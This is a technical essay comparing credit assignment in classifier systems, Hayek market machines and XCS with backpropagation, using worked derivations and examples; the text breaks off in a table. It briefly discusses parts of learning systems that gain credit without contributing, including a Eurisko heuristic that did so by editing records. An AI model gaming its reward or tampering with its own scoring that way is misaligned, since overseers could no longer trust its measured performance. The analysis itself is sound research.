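The strongest reason for caution about Hayek is that another group had trouble getting it to work. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that Hayek4, a successor to the version that produced the 200-block result, evolved a set of five rules that could solve Blocks World problems of any size. Kwee and colleagues reimplemented Hayek4 but couldn't get it to find such a solver. Their system typically stopped improving once it reached stacks of five blocks, and they wrote that making Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art".

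They also installed the five known rules by hand, and the system built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When they then allowed programs to have children, with mutation still switched off, progress became much slower. They suspected that the children caused the slowdown, because the system automatically set a new child's bid slightly above the highest competing one, so every child won its first auction whether or not it was any good.

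So the market could support a good solution that already existed, but it had trouble finding one, and its own search procedure added to the difficulty. Baum and Durdanovic had also noticed that new programs often caused failures in their runs, so they computed their progress scores only from problems in which no new program had appeared. Qi and colleagues' training procedure addresses this by removing any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restoring the survivors' wealth and running the task again.

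Kwee and colleagues allowed each program only one rule, paid a fixed reward of 100 regardless of the size of the problem, and added a method for updating bids. Any of these changes might have affected the result, so it isn't a straightforward failed replication. They also didn't repeat the rule-breaking experiments, so the only evidence for those comes from Baum and Durdanovic's reports.

Their system did solve a small maze where two places looked identical and it needed one bit of memory to tell them apart. The population peaked at 1,000 or more programs and then shrank to 8, which all bid 100, the full value of the reward. The programs' wealth ranged from about 100 to about 950, even though most of them were equally necessary for reaching the food. Wealth in a Hayek machine records past profits, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much a program matters now.

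One of the eight programs was needed only because of a flaw in another. The program that moved north from the start would act only if the memory bit was 1. When the bit was 0, an extra program set it to 1, the north program moved, and on the left-hand route a third program then had to set it back to 0. The extra program paid 100 for the world and sold it for 100. Since the reward didn't depend on the number of steps, only the tiny computing tax discouraged the extra ones. The extra program wasn't a parasite in this population, because deleting it would have stranded the animal, but a slightly better north program would have made it redundant.

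### Breeding rules by accuracy

Wilson's XCS, which he introduced in 1995, goes after over-general rules, the kind that caused the long collapses in Cliff and Ross's corridor. It keeps three numbers for each rule: a prediction $p$ of the payoff that follows its action, an estimate $\varepsilon$ of how far off that prediction usually is, and a fitness $F$. When a payoff $P$ arrives, each rule that proposed the chosen action updates its numbers, with a small learning rate $\beta$:

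$$p \leftarrow p + \beta\,(P - p), \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta\,(|P - p| - \varepsilon)$$

XCS then turns the error into an accuracy $\kappa$, which is 1 for errors within a small tolerance and falls steeply beyond it. A rule's fitness moves towards its share of the total accuracy of the rules that proposed the same action in the same situation:

$$F_i \leftarrow F_i + \beta\left(\frac{\kappa_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j} - F_i\right)$$

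The genetic algorithm chooses parents by fitness, which depends on how accurately a rule predicts its payoff. The system still chooses actions by predicted payoff, giving more weight to the predictions of fitter rules. A rule that correctly predicts a payoff of zero can therefore leave more descendants than one that earns a lot but predicts its payoff poorly.

In the first of two equally common situations, going south is right and pays 1,000. In the second, going north is right and pays 300. A wrong move pays nothing. A rule that goes south in both situations earns 500 on average, while a precise rule that goes north only in the second earns 300. If a rule's strength depends on its average income, the south rule is stronger, so it wins even in the situation where it is wrong, and it has more offspring. Under XCS, the south rule's prediction settles around 500 and is off by about 500 every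 time, so its accuracy is practically zero. The precise rule always predicts its 300 correctly and gets nearly all the offspring.

In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs, Worthy and Spears call such rules the Achilles' heel of the traditional systems and show that they depend on the reward function. In the example, if both correct moves earned a reward of 1,000, the sloppy rule's 500 would lose to either precise rule even in a system based on strength. Designing better rewards would not avoid the problem in most tasks of interest. *Strength or Accuracy?* shows that non-trivial tasks with several steps have unequal rewards built in, because the expected reward from a correct action varies from place to place. *On accuracy-based fitness* compares choosing parents by strength and by accuracy in a simple mathematical model of a one-step task, and also finds that accuracy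 has a clear benefit in dealing with over-general rules.

XCS also has weaknesses. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* distinguishes over-general rules with high strength ("strong" rules) from those with high fitness ("fit" rules). As Lanzi points out, fitness is relative, so a rule that is the only one to apply in a situation has high fitness even if its predictions are poor, and it may reproduce. Noisy rewards can presumably cause trouble too. If the right action earns a reward of 0 or 1,000 at random, the best possible rule for that situation looks as inaccurate as a poor one.

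Accuracy-based fitness corrects the overvaluation of R4 only if the system has separate rules for positions A and B. If R6 is the only rule for the last move from both, it keeps its high fitness because it has no competitors. Its prediction averages over wins and losses, so R4 appears to lead somewhere worth about 500 and again looks better than R5. If the genetic algorithm produces a separate version of R6 for each position, these versions will be accurate and replace the original. R4's prediction then drops to zero. XCS may well keep R4 in the population because that prediction is accurate, but it will no longer choose R4's move except when exploring. Hayek and XCS work in very different ways, but both need a component that distinguishes the two positions to stop favoring R4.

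### Six conditions that made internal rent-seeking possible

The six conditions below are inferred from these experiments taken together, since none of the researchers drew up a general list of what lets a part gain credit without helping the whole. The evidence for the conditions is uneven. They are conditions for internal rent-seeking, conclusion (b), and can't be used to tell whether a part has a goal.

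1. **Each part has its own account.** Grefenstette varied this when he compared classifier systems with systems that scored whole lists of rules. The list-based systems did better, but they also held far more rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate accounts.

2. **A part can gain credit without improving the whole.** This has the best experimental support, since a change in the payment scheme alone was enough to bring R4 down. Baum and Durdanovic's experiments with free money point the same way, with less detail.

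3. **A part can influence its own credit.** This is inferred from the cases: Holland's parasite did it by timing, R4 by the position it led to, and H59 by editing records. Lenat did put some of Eurisko's code out of the heuristics' reach, but he didn't publish a before-and-after comparison. It would also be hard to vary this condition without changing how easily parts can gain unearned credit.

4. **Credit buys survival, influence or copies.** The comparisons between XCS and older systems varied this, since XCS breeds rules by accuracy and not by income. They concern over-general rules more than parasites in the strict sense. Copying isn't essential to the problem, because R4 did its damage with the genetic algorithm switched off. It needed only enough strength to win at the fork.

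5. **New variants keep arriving.** Kwee and colleagues switched the creation of new programs off and on, and a working solution suffered when it was on. What they saw was probably disruption by untested newcomers, though, and not a parasite growing rich. A supply of variants also cuts both ways. Some process has to produce a parasite in the first place (Grefenstette put R4 in by hand), but the same process can produce the specialist that drives R6 out of business.

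6. **Credit lasts.** This too is inferred. If Grefenstette's system had reset every strength after each game, R6 would have had no winnings to pass on to R4. Baum and Durdanovic's computing tax is the closest thing to a test, but it drained wealth from all programs at once and destroyed the economy. Lasting credit isn't harmful in itself, either. Rules also kept their strengths from game to game under profit-sharing, where R4 ended up with almost nothing.

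## How backpropagation gives credit to a part: derivation and worked example

R4, the losing move in Grefenstette's game, gained strength from winnings that another rule had accumulated in other games. Backpropagation instead calculates how much each part affects the loss on the current example, without storing credit from other examples. The house-price network has only two hidden units, so it is small enough to show this calculation.

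### Credit for one hidden unit

Suppose one hidden unit has outgoing weight $v = 0.8$ and, for a particular house, activity $h = 0.5$, so it adds $vh = 0.4$ to the estimate. The other hidden unit adds 0.3, which makes the estimate $\hat y = 0.7$. The recorded price is $y = 1.0$ in the training program's units, so the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y - y)^2$ is 0.045.

A change in $h$ affects the loss only by changing the estimate. The chain rule of calculus says that the overall rate is then the product of the two separate rates:

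$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial h} = (\hat y - y)\,v = -0.3 \times 0.8 = -0.24$$

We can check this by raising $h$ from 0.50 to 0.51. The estimate becomes 0.708, and the loss falls by 0.0024 to about 0.0426. This fall is 0.24 times the change in $h$.

This derivative is the unit's credit, with a minus sign when more of the unit would help. It measures the effect of a small change in the unit's activity on the actual loss for this house, holding the weights and the other units beside it fixed. (Economists would call such a quantity a shadow price.)

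The derivative for one of the unit's incoming weights is the unit's credit times the slope of the unit's curve times the input the weight carries. If the slope at this point is 0.25 and the input is 2, the derivative is $-0.24 \times 0.25 \times 2 = -0.12$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.012.

In a deeper network, a unit usually feeds several later units. Its credit is then a sum over them:

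$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is the total input to later unit $j$, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) starts at the output and applies this formula one layer at a time, so each layer reuses the results of the layer after it. This reuse makes the method fast. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, compares it with changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network, which would take a million and one runs for a million weights. Backpropagation gets the same derivatives with about as much computation as two runs.

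### An idle unit, a harmful unit and a mixed one

Suppose the network also has a hidden unit that is active whenever the estimate is right but has no connection to the output. Changing its activity doesn't affect the estimate, so its credit is zero and its incoming weights don't change. In a classifier system, a rule that behaved this way could be well rewarded, because a rule active at the right moment took an equal share of the reward even if it contributed nothing.

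Suppose the unit is connected to the output with a weight of zero. The derivative for that weight is $(\hat y - y)\,h$. The unit is active only when the estimate is right, so one of the two factors is always zero, and the unit gets no credit for being active during a success. Gradient descent would connect the unit only if its activity tracked the remaining errors, in which case connecting it would reduce them.

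Plain gradient descent doesn't remove the idle unit either. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues added weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update. After long training, they wrote, the size of each weight showed how useful it was for reducing the error, because a weight stayed large only if the gradient kept pushing against the decay. Over that experiment's 1,500 updates, a weight without that push would shrink to about 5% of its starting size.

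Training reduces the influence of a unit that adds to the error. Suppose the estimate is 1.2 when the price is 1.0, and a unit with activity 0.6 and outgoing weight 0.5 contributes to the overestimate. The derivative is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for its activity and $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ for its outgoing weight. Both are positive, so training lowers the unit's activity and its outgoing weight. If the estimate stays too high whenever the unit is active, the weight eventually becomes negative, and the unit starts to correct the error it used to cause. A bad rule in Holland's system couldn't change in this way because its action was fixed. It could only lose strength until something replaced it.

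A unit on a nearly flat stretch of its activation curve is a partial exception. Its slope there is close to zero, so its incoming weights barely change, however much harm the unit does. But the derivative for its outgoing weight doesn't include that slope, so training can still disconnect the unit.

A unit can reduce the error on some inputs and increase it on others. Suppose a unit has activity 1 for two equally common kinds of house. Without it, the network prices farmhouses 0.3 too low and bungalows 0.1 too high. Its outgoing weight adds the same amount to both prices, and the average loss is lowest when that amount is 0.1. Farmhouses are then 0.2 too low and bungalows 0.2 too high. The average loss has fallen from 0.025 to 0.020, so the unit is worth keeping, even though it has doubled the error on bungalows. The gradients from the two kinds of house are now equal and opposite, so the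 outgoing weight stops changing.

Training can improve the unit if small steps can separate its helpful effects from its harmful ones. If the farmhouses are older, changing the weight from the age input can do this. That weight's derivative multiplies each house's error by the house's age before averaging, so the two errors no longer cancel. Training makes the unit respond more to old houses and less to new ones, and each step lowers the loss. A Hayek machine or XCS needed a mutation to produce a specialist, whereas gradient descent can gradually turn a generalist into one.

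The harm stays if none of the unit's inputs distinguishes the two kinds of house, or if the separation needs several weights to change together and every small step on the way raises the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent can get stuck in such places, called local minima, but they found that it very rarely got stuck in one much worse than the best solution. The bad cases came from networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few connections opened ways around the barriers. These findings came from small networks and concerned the total error, and a network with a low total error can still contain some bundled harm. The harmful part of a bundle can persist without any means of protecting itself because it is attached to something useful.

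### Is backpropagation a corrected bucket brigade?

Abram Demski claims in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that backpropagation is essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade attempted. The claim holds up well for R4, which prospered because R6's strength mixed wins with losses. In a network version, a unit r4 would be active only in games from position B and would feed a unit r6 that helps in games from A and hurts in games from B. Backpropagation computes r6's credit separately for each game. The weight from r4 to r6 changes only in games from B, because r4 is inactive in the others. In those games a more active r6 increases the loss, so the weight falls, and r4 gets no credit for what r6 achieves in games from A.

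Backpropagation therefore makes two corrections. The credit a unit passes back to an earlier unit depends on how much the earlier unit influenced it, so idle units get none. The credit also reflects the consequences in the current example instead of an average over many situations. Of the six conditions for internal rent-seeking, these corrections bear most directly on whether a part can gain credit without improving the whole.

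The bucket brigade also had a second job, assigning credit over time, because its rules acted on a maze or a game and the reward arrived many moves later. Backpropagation needs a derivative at every link, and a game board doesn't supply one. Demski credits a separate invention, Q-learning, with handling this part of the problem. Q-learning learns to forecast the future reward of each action and uses the forecasts as feedback. In his view, the old dispute between Holland's approach and the breeding of whole rule lists confused the question of whether to assign credit to individual pieces with the question of whether to learn during the task. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* also keeps the two jobs apart. It compares markets to backpropagation in one analogy and, in another, to the Bellman equation, which values a situation by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows.

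Backpropagation does about half of the bucket brigade's job correctly, but R4's mistake can still occur in the other half. Suppose a network learns Grefenstette's game from forecasts of future reward, and the forecaster gives the same forecast for R6's winning and losing positions. The forecasts then overrate the losing move, as the bids in a Hayek machine or the predictions in XCS can, and backpropagation strengthens whatever in the network favours that move. Each part is credited accurately for its contribution, but the target is wrong. No part gains at the expense of the rest, because the whole network learns the same mistake.

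This problem doesn't arise when the data contain the right answer, such as the recorded price of a house or the next word of a text. Demski describes predictive learning as getting its gradients "for free". For learning to act, he discusses policy-gradient methods, which credit a reward to every action that came before it and rely on averaging to sort out which ones helped. This approach resembles Grefenstette's profit-sharing plan, and its signal is much noisier than one computed from a known answer.

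### Two equally useful paths

Even accurate credit can favour parts that are already strong. For example, suppose a network has one input, fixed at 1, and a target output of 1. Two paths lead from the input to the output. Each path is a chain of two equal weights, and its strength is their product. The first path's weights are both 0.5, so its strength is 0.25, and the second path's weights are both 0.1, so its strength is 0.01. The output is the sum of the two strengths, 0.26, and the error is $e = 1 - 0.26 = 0.74$.

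If a path has weights $a$ and $b$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-b\,e$. Each weight's push is therefore proportional to its partner. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of 0.5 rise by 0.037 and the weights of 0.1 by 0.0074, which is 7.4% in both cases. For continuous gradient descent, where the steps are infinitely small, the strength $u = ab$ of a path with equal weights obeys

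$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\,u\,e$$

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this equation for a single path. With two paths, $e$ is the error that remains after adding both. Since the paths share this error, they grow by the same percentage and the ratio between their strengths stays at 25 to 1. Growth stops when the strengths add up to 1, so the strong path ends at $25/26 \approx 0.96$ and the weak one at $1/26 \approx 0.04$.

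Either path could have done the whole job, and swapping their starting weights would have swapped their results. After training, removing the strong path raises the loss to 0.46, while removing the weak one raises it to only 0.0007. A researcher who judged the paths by removing them would rate the strong one about 625 times as important, even though the difference comes entirely from the starting weights.

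This resembles wealth breeding wealth, because a path grows in proportion to its current size. But the credit is accurate, because a small change to a weight affects the output more when its partner weight is 0.5 than when it is 0.1. A classifier rule is paid every time the system succeeds, and its strength levels off only when its bids match its income. In the network, growth stops once the error is gone, because every derivative is then zero, however strong the path is. If the target later dropped to 0.5, both paths would shrink by half.

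A head start decides which path ends up stronger when both are equally useful, but the stronger path can still be displaced if it leaves errors that the other can reduce. Suppose we add a second, equally common kind of example, also with target 1, on which only the weak path is active. The error on these examples keeps pushing the weak path up after the strong path has fit the original examples. As the weak path approaches 1, the combined output on the original examples exceeds the target, so those examples push both paths down, while the new examples push only the weak path back up. The loss is lowest when the initially weak path produces the entire output and the initially strong path has fallen to zero. Continuous gradient descent gets there, although the last part of the strong path's decline is slow.

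Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse a larger race of this kind. Their networks had to map many kinds of input to many kinds of output, either through a dedicated path for each pair or through a shared one. A shared path learns faster because more of the tasks contribute to its weight updates, so it comes to dominate. When training covered about 40% of the pairs, the networks also handled the pairs they had never seen, both in a toy problem and with altered versions of two standard image datasets. This required small starting weights, since networks with large ones fitted their training pairs without learning a shared representation.

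### What the head start depends on

The proportional growth comes from multiplying weights together. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) proves a general rule for linear networks, whose units simply add up their weighted inputs. In a network of $N$ layers with balanced starting weights, a component of size $u$ changes at a rate proportional to $u^{2-2/N}$, other things being equal. Applied to the two paths, this gives:

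| Weights in each path | Final strengths, starting from 0.25 and 0.01 | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.985 and 0.015 | 66 |

With one weight per path, both paths gain the same amount, so the relative gap between them shrinks, while with three weights it widens. The two-weight case closely resembles the replicator equation, a standard biological model of evolving populations in which each type grows in proportion to its share. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that this equation keeps the ratio between equally good types constant. It finds that the usual gradient method for learning a set of probabilities also concentrates on the best options but doesn't preserve those ratios. So the 25-to-1 result is not a general law of gradient descent.

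It also depends on the two weights in each path being equal. A path with weights of 1 and 0.01 has a strength of 0.01, the same as the weak path, but it initially grows about twice as fast as the path with strength 0.25 because the large weight amplifies every change in the small one. A new path that feeds into an established connection can therefore catch up quickly.

The advantage of having a strong partner also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent derivatives, as the textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* describes. This largely removes the advantage. If all four weights moved by equal steps until the error vanished, the paths would end at about 0.77 and 0.23. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with plain gradient descent tended to learn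 simple features, while those trained with Adam tended to learn a richer set. This is consistent with Adam giving a smaller advantage to whatever grows first, but the experiments didn't test head starts directly.

### Where the derivative misleads

A derivative describes only small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a function that rises steeply and then levels off, $1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. $x$ looks almost irrelevant if judged by the slope, although it produced nearly the whole output.

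In activation patching, researchers replace the activity of a component in a language model with its activity on a different input and record how the output changes. Attribution patching uses the derivative to predict that change, which takes much less computation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods for connections inside a model and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the derivative overestimating effects by a factor of about two. *AtP* (2024) attributes many of the components the derivative misses to responses that level off and to cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) find that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. Correcting for the curvature of that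 response in several small steps cut the error by up to 82% in a model with 8 billion parameters.

These results are a reason not to treat a derivative as a part's total contribution. They are weaker evidence that training goes wrong, because patching makes one large change, whereas gradient descent takes a small step and then computes new derivatives. Training goes wrong when the loss at first stays flat or rises along the path to a better solution.

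Each weight's derivative also measures the effect of changing that weight alone. If both weights in a path are exactly zero, changing either one alone does nothing, so both derivatives are zero and the weights stay at zero, even when raising them together would solve the task. Starting from small random weights avoids this. Changing several weights at once can also overshoot the target. In the version with a single weight per path and an output of 0.26, a learning rate of 1 would raise each weight by 0.74. Either change alone would hit the target exactly, but together they take the output to 1.74, and the next step takes it back to 0.26. A smaller learning rate fixes this.

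Removing one part at a time can similarly miss a part's contribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components flips a decision, but removing any one of them does not, because the others compensate. So a part whose removal leaves the loss unchanged may be a backup rather than a parasite, and the test for conclusion (a) needs to include removing parts in groups.

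Training usually estimates the derivative from a small random batch of examples. The sampling errors tend to cancel over many batches, but a part that is rarely needed gets little credit in the meantime. If a unit matters for one example in a thousand and each batch holds 32 examples, about 97% of batches contain no example that needs it. With the weight decay that Rumelhart and colleagues used, its weights would shrink by about 6% between batches that do. A useful part can be lost this way if the occasional updates that strengthen it are too small to offset the decay, much as a run of bad luck could bankrupt a useful program in a Hayek machine.

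## Does backpropagation have prices, wealth and owners? Formal comparisons of markets and networks

Backpropagation gives every unit a number that looks like a price, and training leaves some connections much larger than others, which looks a bit like wealth. Researchers have compared markets and networks formally since the late 1980s. Some of their results concern what the two can compute, and others concern how they learn. Parasites come from how a system learns, so it matters a lot whether a given result preserves the learning process or only what the system can compute.

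### The same network under different training

The most literal comparison is *Mapping Classifier Systems Into Neural Networks* by Davis (1989), which shows how to turn a simple classifier system into a neural network that behaves identically. Each rule becomes a small group of threshold units, which output 1 if their total input exceeds a set level and 0 otherwise. For a rule with the condition 10#, three connections with weights 1, −1 and 0 carry the three digits of a message to a matching unit, which also receives a constant input of 3 and has a threshold of 3.9. The message 101 produces a total of 4 and switches the unit on, while 111 and 001 each produce 3 and leave it off.

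These weights encode only what the rule does, and its strength is a separate number attached to the group. The surrounding program handles bids and rewards as in Holland's system, and its genetic algorithm overwrites the weights of weak groups with the offspring of strong ones. If both systems draw the same random numbers, they make the same choices at every step.

Any failure of the original system can therefore also occur in the network. A group that does no useful work but is active when a reward arrives receives the same share as the group that produced the reward. So building a learner out of units and connections doesn't protect it from parasites. But this is little evidence about gradient descent, because gradient descent can't train Davis's networks. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Davis points out that his networks lack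 the smooth curves that backpropagation needs.

Neural networks can also be translated into classifier systems. Davis writes that Belew and Gherrity had already found a way to do this for a working network, but without its learning procedure. He reports a different technique that also carries over the learning, provided one restricts the form of both systems. These translations show that each kind of system is flexible enough to imitate the other, much as an interpreter for one programming language can be written in another. They don't prove that the two are the same, and Davis thought the two sorts of algorithm were probably distinct as people normally used them.

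He also recommended that neural network researchers borrow strengths and breeding from classifier systems, because these seemed to improve performance. The failures of bidding-agent systems would be far more relevant to a network trained that way than to one trained by plain gradient descent.

Smith and Cribbs made a more modest claim in *Is a Learning Classifier System a Type of Neural Network?* (1994). They call the relationship a simple analogy and try it out by building a network that works like a classifier system. They consider the genetic algorithm the main distinguishing feature of classifier systems, because it breeds a diverse population whose members have to cooperate. People who applied genetic algorithms to neural networks usually bred whole networks to get a single good one. Holland's system differs in the same way from LS-1, which scored complete lists of rules.

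*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* proves a newer result of this type by constructing a market that performs the same computation as an ordinary multilayer network. Each agent is a complete layer with fixed weights. The agents trade the current state of the computation, so the agent for the second layer buys the output of the first, transforms it and sells it on. The proof gives wealth only to agents whose weights match a layer of the original network. Bids can't exceed wealth, so agents with any other weights can't compete.

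Training in this market is unlike gradient descent because no agent's weights ever change. Payments work as in a Hayek machine, and the system learns by adding agents with other weights and letting wealth shift between them. The paper concedes that listing agents blindly is less efficient than a search guided by gradients. It also builds the market from an existing network and gives the right agents their wealth from the start, so the theorem doesn't show that such a market could find the network's layers or keep them. One reason to doubt that it could is that Kwee and colleagues' Hayek machine could use five good rules installed by hand but couldn't discover them.

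### Neurons as traders

*Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) makes a closer comparison by treating learning itself as trade in a simplified model of brain cells. A neuron in this model spikes (outputs a 1) when its weighted input exceeds a threshold. Each incoming connection acts as a trader that invests in its own weight. The investment pays off when the neurons at both ends of the connection spike together and a reward signal follows.

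Let $m$ be the average reward signal over time, counting every moment without a joint spike as zero. One of Balduzzi's cost functions charges $w^2/2\eta$ for a weight of $w$, where a higher $\eta$ makes weight cheaper. Leaving out a term for the threshold, the trader's expected profit is

$$m\,w - \frac{w^2}{2\eta}$$

This is highest at $w = \eta m$. Suppose the two neurons spike together a fifth of the time and the reward signal averages 0.5 when they do. Then $m$ is 0.1, and with $\eta = 2$ the weight settles at 0.2. Balduzzi's main theorem generalizes this. Under a technical assumption that rules out sudden drops in reward, the best weights encode the reward a neuron can expect after each kind of joint spike.

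A weight like this works much like a rule's strength. Under the bucket brigade, the strength of a rule with a steady income settles at that income divided by the fraction it bids. In Balduzzi's model, $m$ replaces the income and $1/\eta$ replaces the bidding fraction. Both the weight and the strength track the reward that arrives when the part is active, whether or not the part was needed.

Balduzzi's model can therefore still give each redundant input the full reward. Suppose one input is enough to make a neuron spike, and a second input always fires at the same time. Both connections receive the same reward signal, so both settle at the same weight, although the neuron would do just as well without the second one. Under gradient descent, redundant inputs also gain weight, but only until they have removed the error they share.

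Most neurons in a brain, or in a deep network, never receive a reward directly. Balduzzi therefore has each neuron estimate how useful it is to others. He defines a neuron's usefulness as the total weight that downstream neurons place on its spikes, counting only the downstream neurons that spike along with it. A neuron can't observe those weights, so it learns feedback connections that record how often others use its output. This record serves as its reward, so the neuron adjusts its own reward as it learns. Balduzzi acknowledges that the record could be too high or too low, but it closely matched the true weights in his simulations.

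In one of these simulations, a network had to anticipate where a moving target was heading. When only the final motor connections learned, 95% of its responses were correct, and it made 243 correct responses per 1,000 time steps. When the earlier and feedback connections learned as well, these figures rose to 98% and 672. So passing incentives backwards helped on an easy task. Balduzzi didn't test whether any connections received payment without contributing.

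This scheme resembles backpropagation but is not the same. Balduzzi's *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) describes backpropagation itself as a game in which each layer is a player that chooses its own weights. All players share the network's loss, so none can reduce its own loss by increasing another's. Balduzzi adds that the description works equally well if the players are single units, layers or entire networks. Backpropagation computes the same derivatives wherever we draw the boundaries between players, but a Hayek machine cannot assign a reward without a record of which program owns the world.

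### A gradient is a shadow price

The strongest formal link between backpropagation and economics is the shadow price, the amount by which an overall objective would improve if slightly more of an intermediate good were available. A factory can calculate a shadow price for a good it never buys or sells. The derivatives for a network's units are exactly such prices, as a chain of two layers shows.

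Let the first layer turn an input $x$ into $z_1 = f_1(x, w_1)$, and let the second turn that into an output $z_2 = f_2(z_1, w_2)$. We want to maximise a value $V(z_2)$, which can simply be the loss with its sign reversed. Instead of substituting one formula into the other, treat $z_1$ and $z_2$ as free quantities and add the two production formulas as constraints. The standard method for problems with constraints, due to Lagrange, attaches a multiplier to each:

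$$\mathcal{L} = V(z_2) + \lambda_1\,[f_1(x, w_1) - z_1] + \lambda_2\,[f_2(z_1, w_2) - z_2]$$

At a solution, small changes in $z_1$ and $z_2$ must leave $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged. Setting those two derivatives to zero gives

$$\lambda_2 = V'(z_2), \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2\,\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}$$

The second equation is the backpropagation formula. And $\lambda_1$ is a shadow price, because a tiny extra amount $\epsilon$ of $z_1$, supplied for free, would raise $V$ by $\lambda_1 \epsilon$.

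For example, let each layer multiply its input by its weight, with $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.8$. Then $z_1$ is 0.5 and $z_2$ is 0.4. If the target is 1, half the squared error is 0.18. The price of the output is $\lambda_2 = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and the price of the intermediate good is $\lambda_1 = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$.

If each layer is a firm that takes these prices as given and tries to increase its profit, the first firm's revenue is $\lambda_1 w_1 x$, so raising $w_1$ increases its profit at a rate of $\lambda_1 x = 0.48$. The second firm's revenue is $\lambda_2 w_2 z_1$, so raising $w_2$ increases its profit at a rate of $\lambda_2 z_1 = 0.3$. Apart from the sign, these are exactly the derivatives that gradient descent uses, so the two firms would change their weights exactly as training does. This supports the market analogy, but the same prices also make it hard for a parasite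 to profit, because a firm can raise its profit by a small step only if the step also improves the final output.

In 1988, Le Cun derived backpropagation using Lagrange multipliers in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation*. In *Mates of Costate* (2016), Recht identifies this derivation as the method of adjoints, an older technique from optimal control, and finds it easier to follow than the usual account.

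John Wentworth's *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (2018) describes a supply chain in which one company makes ethylene from natural gas, another makes plastic from the ethylene, and a third makes food containers from the plastic. If every company maximises its profit and is too small to affect prices, the price of the plastic, measured in containers, is the derivative of container output with respect to plastic. The same holds for the ethylene. But Wentworth shows this only for a market in equilibrium. Outside equilibrium, he compares the market to an unusual variant of gradient descent, in which firms use local information to move in a generally good direction. Backpropagation doesn't need the network to be in equilibrium, since it can calculate the derivatives even for random weights.

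Unlike most market prices, the prices in a network can also fall to zero or below. In the two-layer chain, they are zero when the output hits the target and negative when it overshoots, because more of the good would then do harm. Holland's rules could only make positive bids, so a rule whose message did harm might receive nothing, but other rules could not charge it for the harm.

### Computed prices and bargained ones

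A neural network's prices can be computed in one backward pass from the output, whereas a real market has to discover its prices. Vieira (2017), in *backprop is not just the chain rule*, explains why this takes so little computation. The equations for the multipliers, which act as the prices, form a linear system, and in a network without loops each multiplier depends only on those later in the computation. The program can therefore solve for the last one first and substitute backwards. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, while a general method for linear systems would take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables.

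Vieira notes that the multipliers could take values other than those backpropagation assigns. Some researchers have built learners on this idea. *Constrained Differential Optimization for Neural Networks* (1988) uses extra "neurons" that estimate the multipliers, following equations that the economist Kenneth Arrow first proposed as a model of an economy. The Local Propagation algorithm of Marra, Tiezzi and colleagues (2020) searches for weights, unit outputs and multipliers together, using only local updates.

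The multipliers in such methods can act like bargained prices. In the two-layer chain, suppose the second layer is working as if it had 0.6 units of $z_1$ while the first layer supplies only 0.5. A simple rule in Arrow's style raises $\lambda_1$ in proportion to the shortage of 0.1, and lowers it when there is a surplus. The price carries over from one step to the next, and while it is still adjusting it can be wrong, giving the first layer too much or too little credit for its output. Ordinary backpropagation can't misprice credit in this way, because it calculates prices from scratch for every batch of examples.

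At the prices above, the second layer makes no profit. It sells 0.4 units at 0.6 each, for a revenue of 0.24, and buys 0.5 units at 0.48 each, which also costs 0.24. The first layer makes no profit either, if we price the original input in the same way. This holds for any layer that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, because its output is worth the same as its input. A layer with diminishing returns would make a profit. If the second layer's output were the square root of its input, its input would cost only half its revenue.

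But backpropagation never adds that profit to a balance, and the next update doesn't depend on it. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, agents can calculate the prices they offer by the same chain rule, but their bids can't exceed their wealth, so wealth can distort even correctly calculated prices. If the agent for the second layer had only 0.05, it could offer no more than that for goods worth 0.24 to it, and the agent for the first layer would get about a fifth of the credit it deserved. In backpropagation, a layer passes back the full price however little it has "earned" in the past.

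### The six conditions under gradient descent

The table compares plain gradient descent, which repeatedly computes a gradient and takes a step, with the six conditions inferred from the classifier and Hayek experiments. Some of the closest analogues of these conditions come from common additions to gradient descent, such as weight decay and momentum.

| Condition | Does plain gradient descent meet it? | Nearest analogue | Where the analogue fails |
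|---|---|---|---|
| Each part has its own account | No | The size of a weight, as stored influence; weight decay, as a tax on it | A weight can't spend its size or pay it to another weight |
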